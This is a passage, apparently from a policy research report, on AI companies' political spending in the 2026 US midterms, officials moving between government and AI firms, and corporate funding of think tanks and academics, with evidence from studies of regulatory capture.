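Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action on 12 February, arguing that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on 21 July, bringing the total to $40 million, and said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally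 gave $1 million to the super PAC in Public First Action's network. His gift did not carry that restriction.

Anthropic's gifts could help Public First Action's election work even if the group respects the restriction. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and $20 million of that came from Anthropic. Koltai found that the group transferred $24.3 million to its super PACs, which other donors' money could cover. But if Anthropic's money pays for policy staff and issue ads, the group can send more of the other donors' money to the super PACs. How much more depends on what the group would have done without the gifts, which outsiders can't observe.

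Anthropic had supplied no more than a quarter of Public First Action's money by June, and no more than about 40% after the second gift. It may well be the largest single donor, but these shares cast doubt on the common description of Anthropic, used by Citation Needed, as the network's chief funder. The public cannot identify most of the other donors.

### Meta's committees

Meta funded its own committees, which focused on state elections. One spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including races for comptroller and the state legislature, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta owns AI data centre campuses in Texas, where officials have clashed over whether to regulate such sites. An anonymous tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), put the spending of two Meta committees at $1.6 million by 6 March.

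That figure is a minimum because it stops eight months before the general election. Federal data cannot be used to update it because the FEC does not collect records of donations to state and local candidates. For the same reason, Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, had to search state databases one by one, and found a $5,300 gift to a candidate for governor of Tennessee that federal records did not include.

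### Narrow and broad totals

A narrow rule counts only money from the companies' own accounts. A broad rule adds gifts from their leaders and investors.

| What counts | What it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Company money for elections | Meta's committees, $1.6 million | At least $1.6 million |
| All company money to political groups | Anthropic's gifts, $40 million | At least $41.6 million |
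| Leaders' and investors' gifts to AI-focused groups | $75 million to Leading the Future; $1 million from Amodei | About $118 million |
| Leaders' other large political gifts | Elon Musk, $276 million; Tom Brown, $250,000 | About $394 million |

These totals mix money given with money spent and have different end dates, so they show only orders of magnitude. Musk, who controls xAI's owner, SpaceX, accounts for 70% of the last line. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) cites the New York Times for his donations since July to help Republicans. He has many reasons to give besides AI, including rockets, cars and taxes. The third line is the most useful for studying AI policy, as long as the two networks in it are counted separately.

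The Campaign Legal Center's widely quoted figure of more than $180 million combines gifts from AI developers with those from individuals such as Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and includes money given to both super PACs and dark money groups. Leading the Future's $125 million and Anthropic's $40 million would account for $165 million of it. If Leading the Future received only $76 million, other donors must have given much more than the remaining sum of roughly $15 million.

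Anthropic's $40 million does not fit the Campaign Legal Center's description of all this money as an effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' policies, at least on the terms Anthropic has published. The total also combines money from two networks that spent heavily against each other, so it measures how much money AI has drawn into politics, not the strength of any one position.

### Payments through Delaware companies

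Super PACs must report their donors and the recipients of their spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network's two affiliates sent most of their money to newly created Delaware companies. American Mission paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered ad production, ad placement and consulting.

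In May, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that the companies hide the real suppliers. Birnbaum (2026), reporting on the complaint for Bloomberg, wrote that over 90% of spending went through such companies. Leading the Future says its practices are legal. The FEC has not decided the complaint because it lacks the quorum it needs to act.

Researchers can use suppliers' names to check whether the same consultant works for a super PAC and for the candidate it supports, which may be a sign of illegal coordination.

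### The Bores race and the retreat afterwards

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. Of this, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. As a state legislator, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted $27 million in all. The totals depend on the date of each count and which smaller groups it includes.

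Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, whom neither network had backed. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, even though its rival spent nearly twice as much. But a scorecard that lists the race as a win for Leading the Future is misleading about policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He told the companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and Hashim and Irwin report that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

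Both networks then spent far less. By 26 October, Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general-election races and Public First $1.1 million. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had misjudged how much the public disliked data centres and AI.

Direct spending does not include gifts to other groups, though. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported that in October Public First Action put another $3 million behind Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress. The money went to a separate super PAC, so it is not part of Public First's $1.1 million. Including it would almost quadruple that figure.

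### November's results without the crypto money

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the midterms, according to White's tracker. Published accounts often put spending by "crypto and AI" at $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency groups. The combined total is a poor measure of AI groups' results because $64 million of it went to one crypto-funded race, the Ohio Senate election.

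The day after the election, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the results of 12 competitive races. AI groups spent money on nine of them. The table shows that money separately and includes what the groups spent on the same candidates in primaries.

| Group | Position taken | Spent ($ million) | Wanted result in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | 4.1 | No |
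| Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina 1st | 0.51 | No |
| Public First | For Rhett Marques, Alabama 2nd | 0.96 | No |
| Public First | Against Gabe Evans, Colorado 8th | 0.60 | Yes |
| Public First | For Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | 0.26 | Yes |
| Alliance for a Better Future | For Mike Rogers, Michigan Senate | 1.0 | No |
| Alliance for a Better Future | For Susan Collins, Maine Senate | 0.81 | No |
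| Alliance for a Better Future | For Ashley Hinson, Iowa Senate | 0.17 | No |
| Alliance for a Better Future | For Roger Marshall, Kansas Senate | 0.08 | No |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina 1st | 0.61 | Yes |
| You Can Push Back | For Manny Rutinel, Colorado 8th | 0.98 | Yes |

About $7.6 million went to the losing side and $2.5 million to the winning side. Four other competitive races were still too close to call. Some of the classification is debatable. For example, a crypto billionaire funds You Can Push Back, but the group works mainly for AI regulation.

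Groups that want tighter rules did better in these races, but that may have little to do with AI. All eight candidates in the table who lost were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both chambers, so the results partly reflect which party each group happened to support. Koltai's example ads, from a set of more than 300 online video campaigns, don't mention AI. They praise candidates for fighting the MAGA movement or for belonging to it, depending on the audience, so they gave voters no AI policy to accept or reject.

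Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Bores, the candidate it had spent the most on, had lost in June. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why a win rate misleads

By July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates who had faced a primary had won it (96%), CNBC reported. Public First Action had won 10 of 11 races (91%), losing only the Bores race. Because the two groups have opposite aims, these win rates must mostly reflect something other than success in the argument over regulation.

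What they mostly measure is the choice of races. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were expected to be:

- Where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite, it won 74 of 74.
- In competitive races, it won 10 of 18, or 56%.

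White counted 84 wins, slightly fewer than Fairshake claimed, in 92 races, a win rate of 91%. Fairshake could have raised that rate to 95% without changing any result by making small donations to another 74 safe candidates. Its record is much worse when weighted by money, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

Spending on a safe seat can still make sense. On a podcast accompanying The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. On that theory, the money buys access to someone who would have won anyway, and later committee and floor votes show whether it worked.

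### Better measures, and the question of deterrence

To judge whether a group affects elections, a researcher can compare its wins with the number expected without its help. That number is the sum of its candidates' chances of winning, taken from forecasts made before the group spent anything. White's figures for Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, show how high it can be. In 2024, 27 of the group's 39 endorsed candidates had at least a 90% chance of winning, and another five had at least 75%:

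(27 × 0.90) + (5 × 0.75) = 28.05

The group could therefore expect at least 28 wins, or 72%, even if its other seven candidates had no chance. Only wins beyond the expected number could count in its favour. The analysis also needs to account for national swings by comparing the group's candidates with others from the same party in similar seats. Otherwise, a group that backed Democrats could get credit for wins that were due to a good year for the party.

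Measuring influence on policy requires a separate record of what legislators said, sponsored and voted for before and after a network threatened to spend against them. Comparing them with similar legislators whom no network threatened would help to separate the effect of the threat from a general change in opinion. The same method works for legislators whom a network supports. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin. His re-election alone would not show whether the money influenced him, but it would be worth investigating if he later dropped the bill.

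Threats are harder to study than ads because a successful threat requires no spending. If a legislator quietly drops a bill because a super PAC has $30 million in the bank, election records show only the bank balance. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, especially after it took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 despite the $64 million, and White expects that fear to fade.

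The evidence on whether AI money deters candidates is anecdotal, and most of it suggests that it doesn't. Sledge observed general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety. A Data for Progress poll, commissioned by a group campaigning for tougher regulation, found that about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC backed that candidate. If the finding is right, an AI super PAC's support could hurt a candidate more than its opposition would.

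Bores's defeat remains the main evidence that campaign spending deters legislators from regulating AI. State legislators saw an author of an AI law lose a congressional primary after a hostile campaign costing more than $8 million. Whatever decided the race, some of them may have become more cautious, though Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bill introductions in the 2027 state sessions will allow a first test of deterrence. If it is working, legislators in districts with competitive primaries, who have most to fear from such a campaign, should propose fewer AI bills than colleagues in the same party with safer seats.

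## Who moves between government and AI companies, and does it change decisions?

The revolving door between government and AI companies takes three forms. Some officials leave to work for AI companies, some company staff and investors take government posts, and some former officials lobby their old colleagues for a company. No single register covers all three, so researchers have to combine several sources.

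| Flow | Main sources | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who join companies | Professional profiles and company announcements; in Britain, official advice on former ministers' jobs | People who post no profile; British ministers more than two years out of office |
| Company staff and investors who join government | US financial disclosures and ethics waivers | Which decisions the person handled; posts that outside organisations pay for |
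| Former officials who lobby | US lobbying reports, which list senior government posts from the past 20 years | Most career civil servants; advisers who never register as lobbyists |

The third row means that a former Senate aide who lobbies for OpenAI has to list the Senate job, but a career engineer from a federal testing institute usually doesn't have to list anything, even though the engineer may know more about how the government evaluates models.

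### How many former officials work for AI companies?

Lobbying reports contain enough information to count the former officials among AI companies' registered lobbyists, but the best available count covers hires in any role. By late summer 2026, that count, by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, had found 98 former senior Biden administration staff at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

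That number is hard to interpret. It covers only one party, and an administration whose political appointees all had to find new jobs in January 2025. The group acknowledges that cuts under President Trump may have pushed out some career officials who had planned to stay. It also doesn't report how many people held the posts in question. The share who went to AI companies would be about 10% if 1,000 people held them but about 2.5% if 4,000 did, and in the second case the share joining banks or law firms might be higher.

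A raw count of hires also lumps together people hired for different reasons. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes companies recruiting former intelligence staff to protect themselves from foreign spies. These recruits may bring useful contacts in Washington, but companies don't necessarily hire them for that reason.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

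| Person | Government post | Company role | Date of latest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI and crypto, then co-chair of the president's science council | Partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures | March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House adviser on AI | Previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Left government in June 2026 |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | July 2026 |
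| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Director of Anthropic; earlier a Microsoft executive | February 2026 |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council under Biden | Anthropic | By August 2026 |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor until 2016 | OpenAI | December 2025 |

Former British ministers must seek official advice on any job they take within two years of leaving office. Sunak took his advisory roles during that period, while Osborne took his role seven years after it ended. A dataset built from the official advice would therefore include Sunak but not Osborne.

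The dates when someone joined and left government can miss the business ties they kept while serving, as they do for Sacks. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that limits a person to 130 days of work in a year and lets private employers keep paying them. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted that this allowed him to remain a general partner at Craft Ventures while making policy. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The White House allowed this by granting him ethics waivers, which are public documents explaining why an official may work on matters that affect their investments. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers".

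*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Sacks's term as AI adviser ended in March 2026, when he became co-chair of the science council, whose members include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Six months later, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as the president's top adviser on AI. In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft, Sacks's venture capital firm. Neither executive changed jobs, so a record of job moves would not show this connection.

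*Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Krishnan planned to start an outside institution for AI policy. A count of officials who join AI companies would exclude him. Whether he should be excluded depends partly on who funds the institution.

### Did the hires help?

Accounts of Ball, whose proposal for private governance of AI appeared in 2025, suggest that outsiders may struggle to judge a former official's influence from his job title. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, calls him a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. But three officials told the New York Post that he had exaggerated his part in it, and described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas colleagues regularly ignored. According to SmarterX, which relays the Post's report, White House officials also warned that the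 hire could damage OpenAI's relations with the administration. The officials may have had reasons to belittle Ball, who publicly criticises the government. But if their warning was sincere, OpenAI lost some goodwill by hiring a former insider.

Anthropic recruited from both parties. Besides Liddell and Chhabra, it hired Joel Meyer, who had set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, and two more former National Security Council staffers, according to the Revolving Door Project. The Pentagon nevertheless labelled the company a supply chain risk during their dispute, and the June export controls followed. Fortune (2026) called both actions unprecedented. Anthropic might have fared worse without these hires, but the number of former officials on its payroll was a poor predictor of how the government would treat it.

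In an older European case, two experts independently told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, lobbied on the EU AI Act after co-founding the French AI company Mistral. He sought a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. The case suggests that a new job can change what someone argues for, but it doesn't show how much his former post helped him persuade anyone.

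### Three explanations, with different predictions

One account of the revolving door is a quid pro quo in which officials, while still in office, favour companies that might hire them later.

A rival account, sometimes called regulatory schooling, predicts nearly the opposite. Officials who know complicated rules well can sell that knowledge, so they have reason to write complex rules and enforce them strictly. The harm would then be needlessly complex rules rather than lax ones. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. This fits the account, though the interviewee also stressed those people's connections.

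The remaining possibility is that companies hire former officials for their contacts. If so, these officials are valuable because old colleagues return their calls, and their value should fall when those colleagues leave government. This explanation does not require the official to have done anything improper while in government.

### Lobbyists whose senator leaves

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the effect of contacts on lobbyists' revenue from the effect of knowledge. It examines how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The lobbyist loses the contact at that point but still knows as much about policy.

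Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior. In a 2010 column on an earlier draft of the study, they put the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied which subjects lobbyists work on. When a politician moves from the health committee to the finance committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tend to start working on finance, according to *Connections trump expertise for U.S. federal lobbyists, study suggests* (UBC News, 2011), which describes the research and its data from 1999 to 2008. If clients paid only for expertise, those lobbyists would stay with health. Bertrand and colleagues also identified a group of specialists,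 so expertise matters too, but connections brought higher pay more consistently.

An organisation may also benefit when one of its staff leaves for a government job. McCrain, a political scientist at the University of Utah, used US data from 2001 to 2020 to study lobbying firms and found that a firm's revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, when one of its lobbyists made this move. The same could happen in cases like Sacks and Krishnan, but venture firms earn money differently from lobbying firms, and nobody has measured the effect for them.

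These results all concern what clients pay, so they are good evidence that clients value access. They are weak evidence that access changes laws, because clients could be overpaying.

If companies want contacts, many of the 98 Biden officials they hired lost much of their value to the companies when the administration changed, and would regain it under a Democratic president. The Revolving Door Project makes this argument, describing the hires as a hedge. If companies rush to hire former Democratic congressional staff in early 2027, when the party takes over both chambers, that would support the argument.

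### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence that future jobs affect official decisions comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure comes from comparing decisions made by the same examiner, so it can't be due to lenient examiners being more likely to leave. The patent office assigns applications within a specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from firms they liked.

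That leaves the possibility that an examiner had some innocent reason to favour a particular firm and also to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several checks:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. Grant rates there were 6.2% to 11% higher.
- The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
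- Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

The leniency also lowered patent quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of an invention's importance.

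Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding would leave the same pattern in the data as a deal would. A law firm can therefore benefit without asking for anything, which makes its power to hire a form of leverage. This also makes it very hard to find the proof of industry intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

### Bank regulators tell a different story

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the CVs of about 34,000 current and former US bank regulators from a professional networking site. The main official survey of US workers could not be used instead, because it covers about 60,000 households and included only about two bank examiners a year.

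The study compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. If regulators were earning future jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict. But more left when enforcement was strict, and more people also joined the regulators. That fits regulatory schooling better than a quid pro quo.

Lucca and colleagues call their test naïve in some respects and say it can't rule out favouritism at a finer level. A regulator could be strict with banks in general but lenient with the one they hope to join, and a state-level count would show only the strictness. The patent data would reveal this favouritism because they link each decision to a person and a firm.

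So the two results don't contradict each other, and they may also reflect real differences between the jobs. *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a review of the research, argues that the effects vary by agency. An AI regulator's job could resemble either one. Patent examiners make many small decisions with little supervision, while most decisions about frontier AI are large, rare and shared among several officials. Those officials probably have less room for quiet favours, but each favour could be worth far more.

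### What a usable record would need

Researchers running such tests on AI policy should start with a list of posts chosen before they look at who moved. It might include White House AI advisers, the heads of government model-testing institutes, export control officials and the committee staff who draft AI bills. Without such a list, the sample would favor famous people over obscure ones. The dispute over Ball's seniority would also matter less, because the list would determine whether his post counted.

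The list supplies the denominator. Suppose it has 40 posts, all filled for two years, and six of the people in them leave for frontier AI companies:

6 ÷ (40 × 2) = 0.075, or 7.5 moves per 100 years of service

Calculating the same rate for moves to universities, law firms and other industries would show whether AI companies are unusual. But with so few posts, two extra departures would raise the rate to 10, so small year-to-year changes mean little.

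The quid pro quo account is about behaviour before the move, so the most useful date is when job talks began. Senior US officials must tell their ethics office soon after they start negotiating a job with a private employer, but the public doesn't generally see these notices. The gap between jobs also matters. Financial News (2026) includes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, among the former political figures at AI companies, but he advised Bill Clinton, who left the presidency in 2001. Most of his contacts from that time have presumably left the posts they held then.

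The hardest part is recording which decisions each person handled. Government contracts may be the best place to start, because there are many of them and the winners are public. The analyst could then check whether officials favoured their later employer over its direct rivals. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for tracking former officials who represent companies. Its former staff must file a notice before representing a client there, and they filed 789 notices in five years, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. More than half came from former enforcement staff. A similar rule for agencies that test or buy AI models would produce dated records with names.

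### Governments need people who know the technology

One objection is that governments can't regulate what they don't understand, and much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists worked outside the industry.

Governments also struggle to keep the specialists they have. Of the people who became bank regulators in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years. Among those who started two decades later, 64% did, and the best-educated left soonest. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the White House was losing technical staff by June 2026, as Sacks, Krishnan and a senior cybersecurity adviser left.

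Restrictions on later employment could make this worse. Research published by the Cato Institute found that state laws limiting legislators' later lobbying cut the number of new candidates per district by 0.12, or about 13% of the 0.91 average. The mechanism should be similar for engineers, as fewer people will want a job that limits where they can work next. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone don't justify such restrictions. The prospect of a better job may draw talented people to the patent office and make them work harder.

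These are good arguments for letting people move, but not for letting officials keep their investments. Sacks would have known just as much about the industry if Craft had sold its AI holdings, though he might not have taken the post. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that the White House scaled back his role because he did not want to divest from the firm. A government that grants a waiver to recruit an expert is accepting a conflict of interest, and it should at least record which decisions the official took part in.

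Some expertise reaches government without a publicly recorded change of employer. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that certain government roles depend on outside funding and that companies can help provide it. A former congressional staffer told them that more technical knowledge in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because the staff spot unworkable ideas, or because they share the industry's assumptions. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare the advice of industry-funded staff with that of equally qualified staff paid by the government.

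## Which think tanks, researchers and advocacy groups do AI companies fund?

Companies can fund policy advice to government without hiring the advisers, by giving money to think tanks, universities, trade associations, fellowships and advocacy groups whose staff write reports, testify and comment on proposed rules. According to Wei and colleagues, such funding leads to capture only if it changes what a recipient does and the recipient then changes a decision. Most public records show only that a payment was made, and they often appear long afterwards.

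### What can be traced, and how late

| Route | Public record | Delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company foundations | US tax returns, with recipients and amounts | Up to about two years | Gifts from the company's own accounts |
| Think tanks | Voluntary donor lists, often in bands | Months to over a year | Many publish no list |
| Trade associations | Membership lists that some companies publish | Up to a year | Amounts paid |
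| Universities | Funding statements in papers; academics' CVs | Until the paper appears | Gifts to a department; free computing |
| Fellowships | Funders' grant lists; fellows' profiles | Varies | Which funder pays for which fellow |

A US foundation whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May to file its return, or mid-November with an extension. A grant made in January 2025 may therefore not become public until November 2026.

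Think tanks' donor lists can appear within months of the donations. In February 2026, Brookings (2026), a large Washington think tank, published its contributions for the second half of 2025. Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave between $500,000 and $999,999. Brookings does not let corporations give anonymously, but many think tanks disclose less. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) covers 75 US foreign policy think tanks, about 40% of which name no donors. The tracker counts money from governments and Pentagon contractors, so it can't be used to total AI companies' donations. A database described in the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* shows which groups large technology companies have funded.

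Google also publishes a list of the organisations that receive the largest contributions from its US policy team. The 2025 edition lists more than 300 organisations but doesn't give amounts. It includes think tanks of the left and right, civil liberties groups, universities, the trade associations TechNet and NetChoice, and foundations linked to caucuses of state legislators. The Cato Institute, which is also on the list, published the finding that limits on lobbying after leaving office discourage people from running for state legislatures. Companies that hire former officials can use that finding to argue against such limits. Google's funding doesn't make the finding wrong, but a legislator weighing it would want to know about the connection.

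According to Google's *Transparency* page, the company forbids tax-exempt groups from using its payments for political expenditures. The payments can still free other donors' money for that purpose, as can Anthropic's restricted gifts to Public First Action.

### Grants announced in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI awarded 14 policy projects $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names every recipient but not the amount each received. The recipients include the Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation, two think tanks that work on European policy, and the conservative American Enterprise Institute, which is working with the liberal Urban Institute on AI and jobs.

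The projects don't all serve OpenAI's interests. The Abundance Institute will study how states can generate more electricity for data centres, which OpenAI needs. But the Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs of uncontrolled self-improvement in AI systems, and those could become grounds for restricting the company. OpenAI still chose the questions. The grants follow from a policy paper it published in April, and more than 400 people and organisations responded to its call for proposals. All of them, including the hundreds that got no funding, had a reason to spend time on the problems OpenAI had picked. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who also helped found Leading the Future, on the need for ambitious policy ideas.

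Much larger sums are on the way:

- Anthropic has committed $200 million to outside research on the economic effects of AI, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has committed an initial $250 million to work on the same subject, as Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, announced. Part of it will pay for the foundation's own projects.
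- The same foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 US community groups in December 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* adds $9.5 million in further grants and a commitment of another $50 million.

Anthropic's programme began with 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, for a total of at most $2.5 million. The new commitment of $200 million is 80 times that, and would cover about 25 years of federal lobbying at Anthropic's spending rate in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are pledges, not payments, and most of the money may well pay for ordinary economics. Still, lobbying reports leave out the channel where the companies' spending is growing fastest in dollars.

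AI companies also fund researchers through contracts. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures appear widely in AI policy debates, lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as consultations for the EU's AI Office. The list may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, but few groups disclose as much.

### Do nonprofits echo their donors?

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest quantitative evidence that corporate giving is connected with policy advocacy. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and consider them. Bertrand and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by the foundations of large US companies. Their sample has 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that received grants and commented at least once.

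A health charity and a drug company might comment on the same rules simply because both care about health. To deal with this, the study compares each company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years. In any given year, only 0.175% of all possible pairs commented on the same rule. A grant in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points:

0.133 ÷ 0.175 = 76%

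The increase was 46% after further adjustments for how active each company and nonprofit was that year. With these adjustments, grants made the year after a comment showed no such link, which is evidence against companies rewarding nonprofits for comments already made.

Bertrand and colleagues then measured how similar the comments were, using software that compares the distribution of words. After a grant, a pair's comments were more alike than usual for that pair by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a small effect that is only weakly distinguishable from zero statistically. In a separate test, the researchers found no change in how negative the comments were after a grant. They used this result to rule out the possibility that nonprofits were borrowing a donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor. The test also did not detect nonprofits moving towards their donors' positions, though counting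 negative words is a crude way to judge a position on a technical rule.

The last step is to compare each company's comment with the agency's discussion of the comments it received, which accompanies the final rule. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the discussion resembled the company's comment more closely, by about 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly cite commenters also cited the company 33% more often. Adjusting for the company's lobbying of the agency did not change these results. This is good evidence that regulators give more attention to companies whose grantees also comment. It is weaker evidence of influence, because the discussion is separate from the rule's binding text.

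Companies gave an estimated $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, or 47% of what they spent lobbying the agencies concerned. But Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that only 6.3% of corporate charity may be politically motivated.

Nobody has repeated the *Hall of Mirrors* analysis for frontier AI companies, and their grants would be harder to find. The study covers only gifts made through corporate foundations, but OpenAI's August grants came from the company itself.

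### How many academics take technology money?

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) read the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI.

| Group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of those known | Possible range |
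|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column gives a range, from the result if none of the unknown cases had funding to the result if all of them did. The range is wide because so many academics publish too little about their funding to be classified.

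This study's widely repeated figure, that 97% of AI ethics researchers had financial ties to large technology companies, refers to 32 of the 33 researchers whose ties were known. It includes anyone who had ever held a company-funded doctoral place, an internship or a consultancy. Academics who had written on AI ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI researchers, so these numbers are not evidence that companies were singling out their potential critics.

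The study did not test whether funded academics reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. The four universities it covers are among the richest in the field, and its data stop in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, whose purpose in funding research was later exposed by litigation, but they say they cannot prove that technology companies have a similar intent. They also disclose that Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google and was partly funded by an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

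Companies accept that funding can affect research when this helps their case. In 2017 Google dismissed a report on its payments to academics because Oracle, a rival, had funded the report's publisher, Campaign for Accountability. That group also runs the Tech Transparency Project.

### Google and New America

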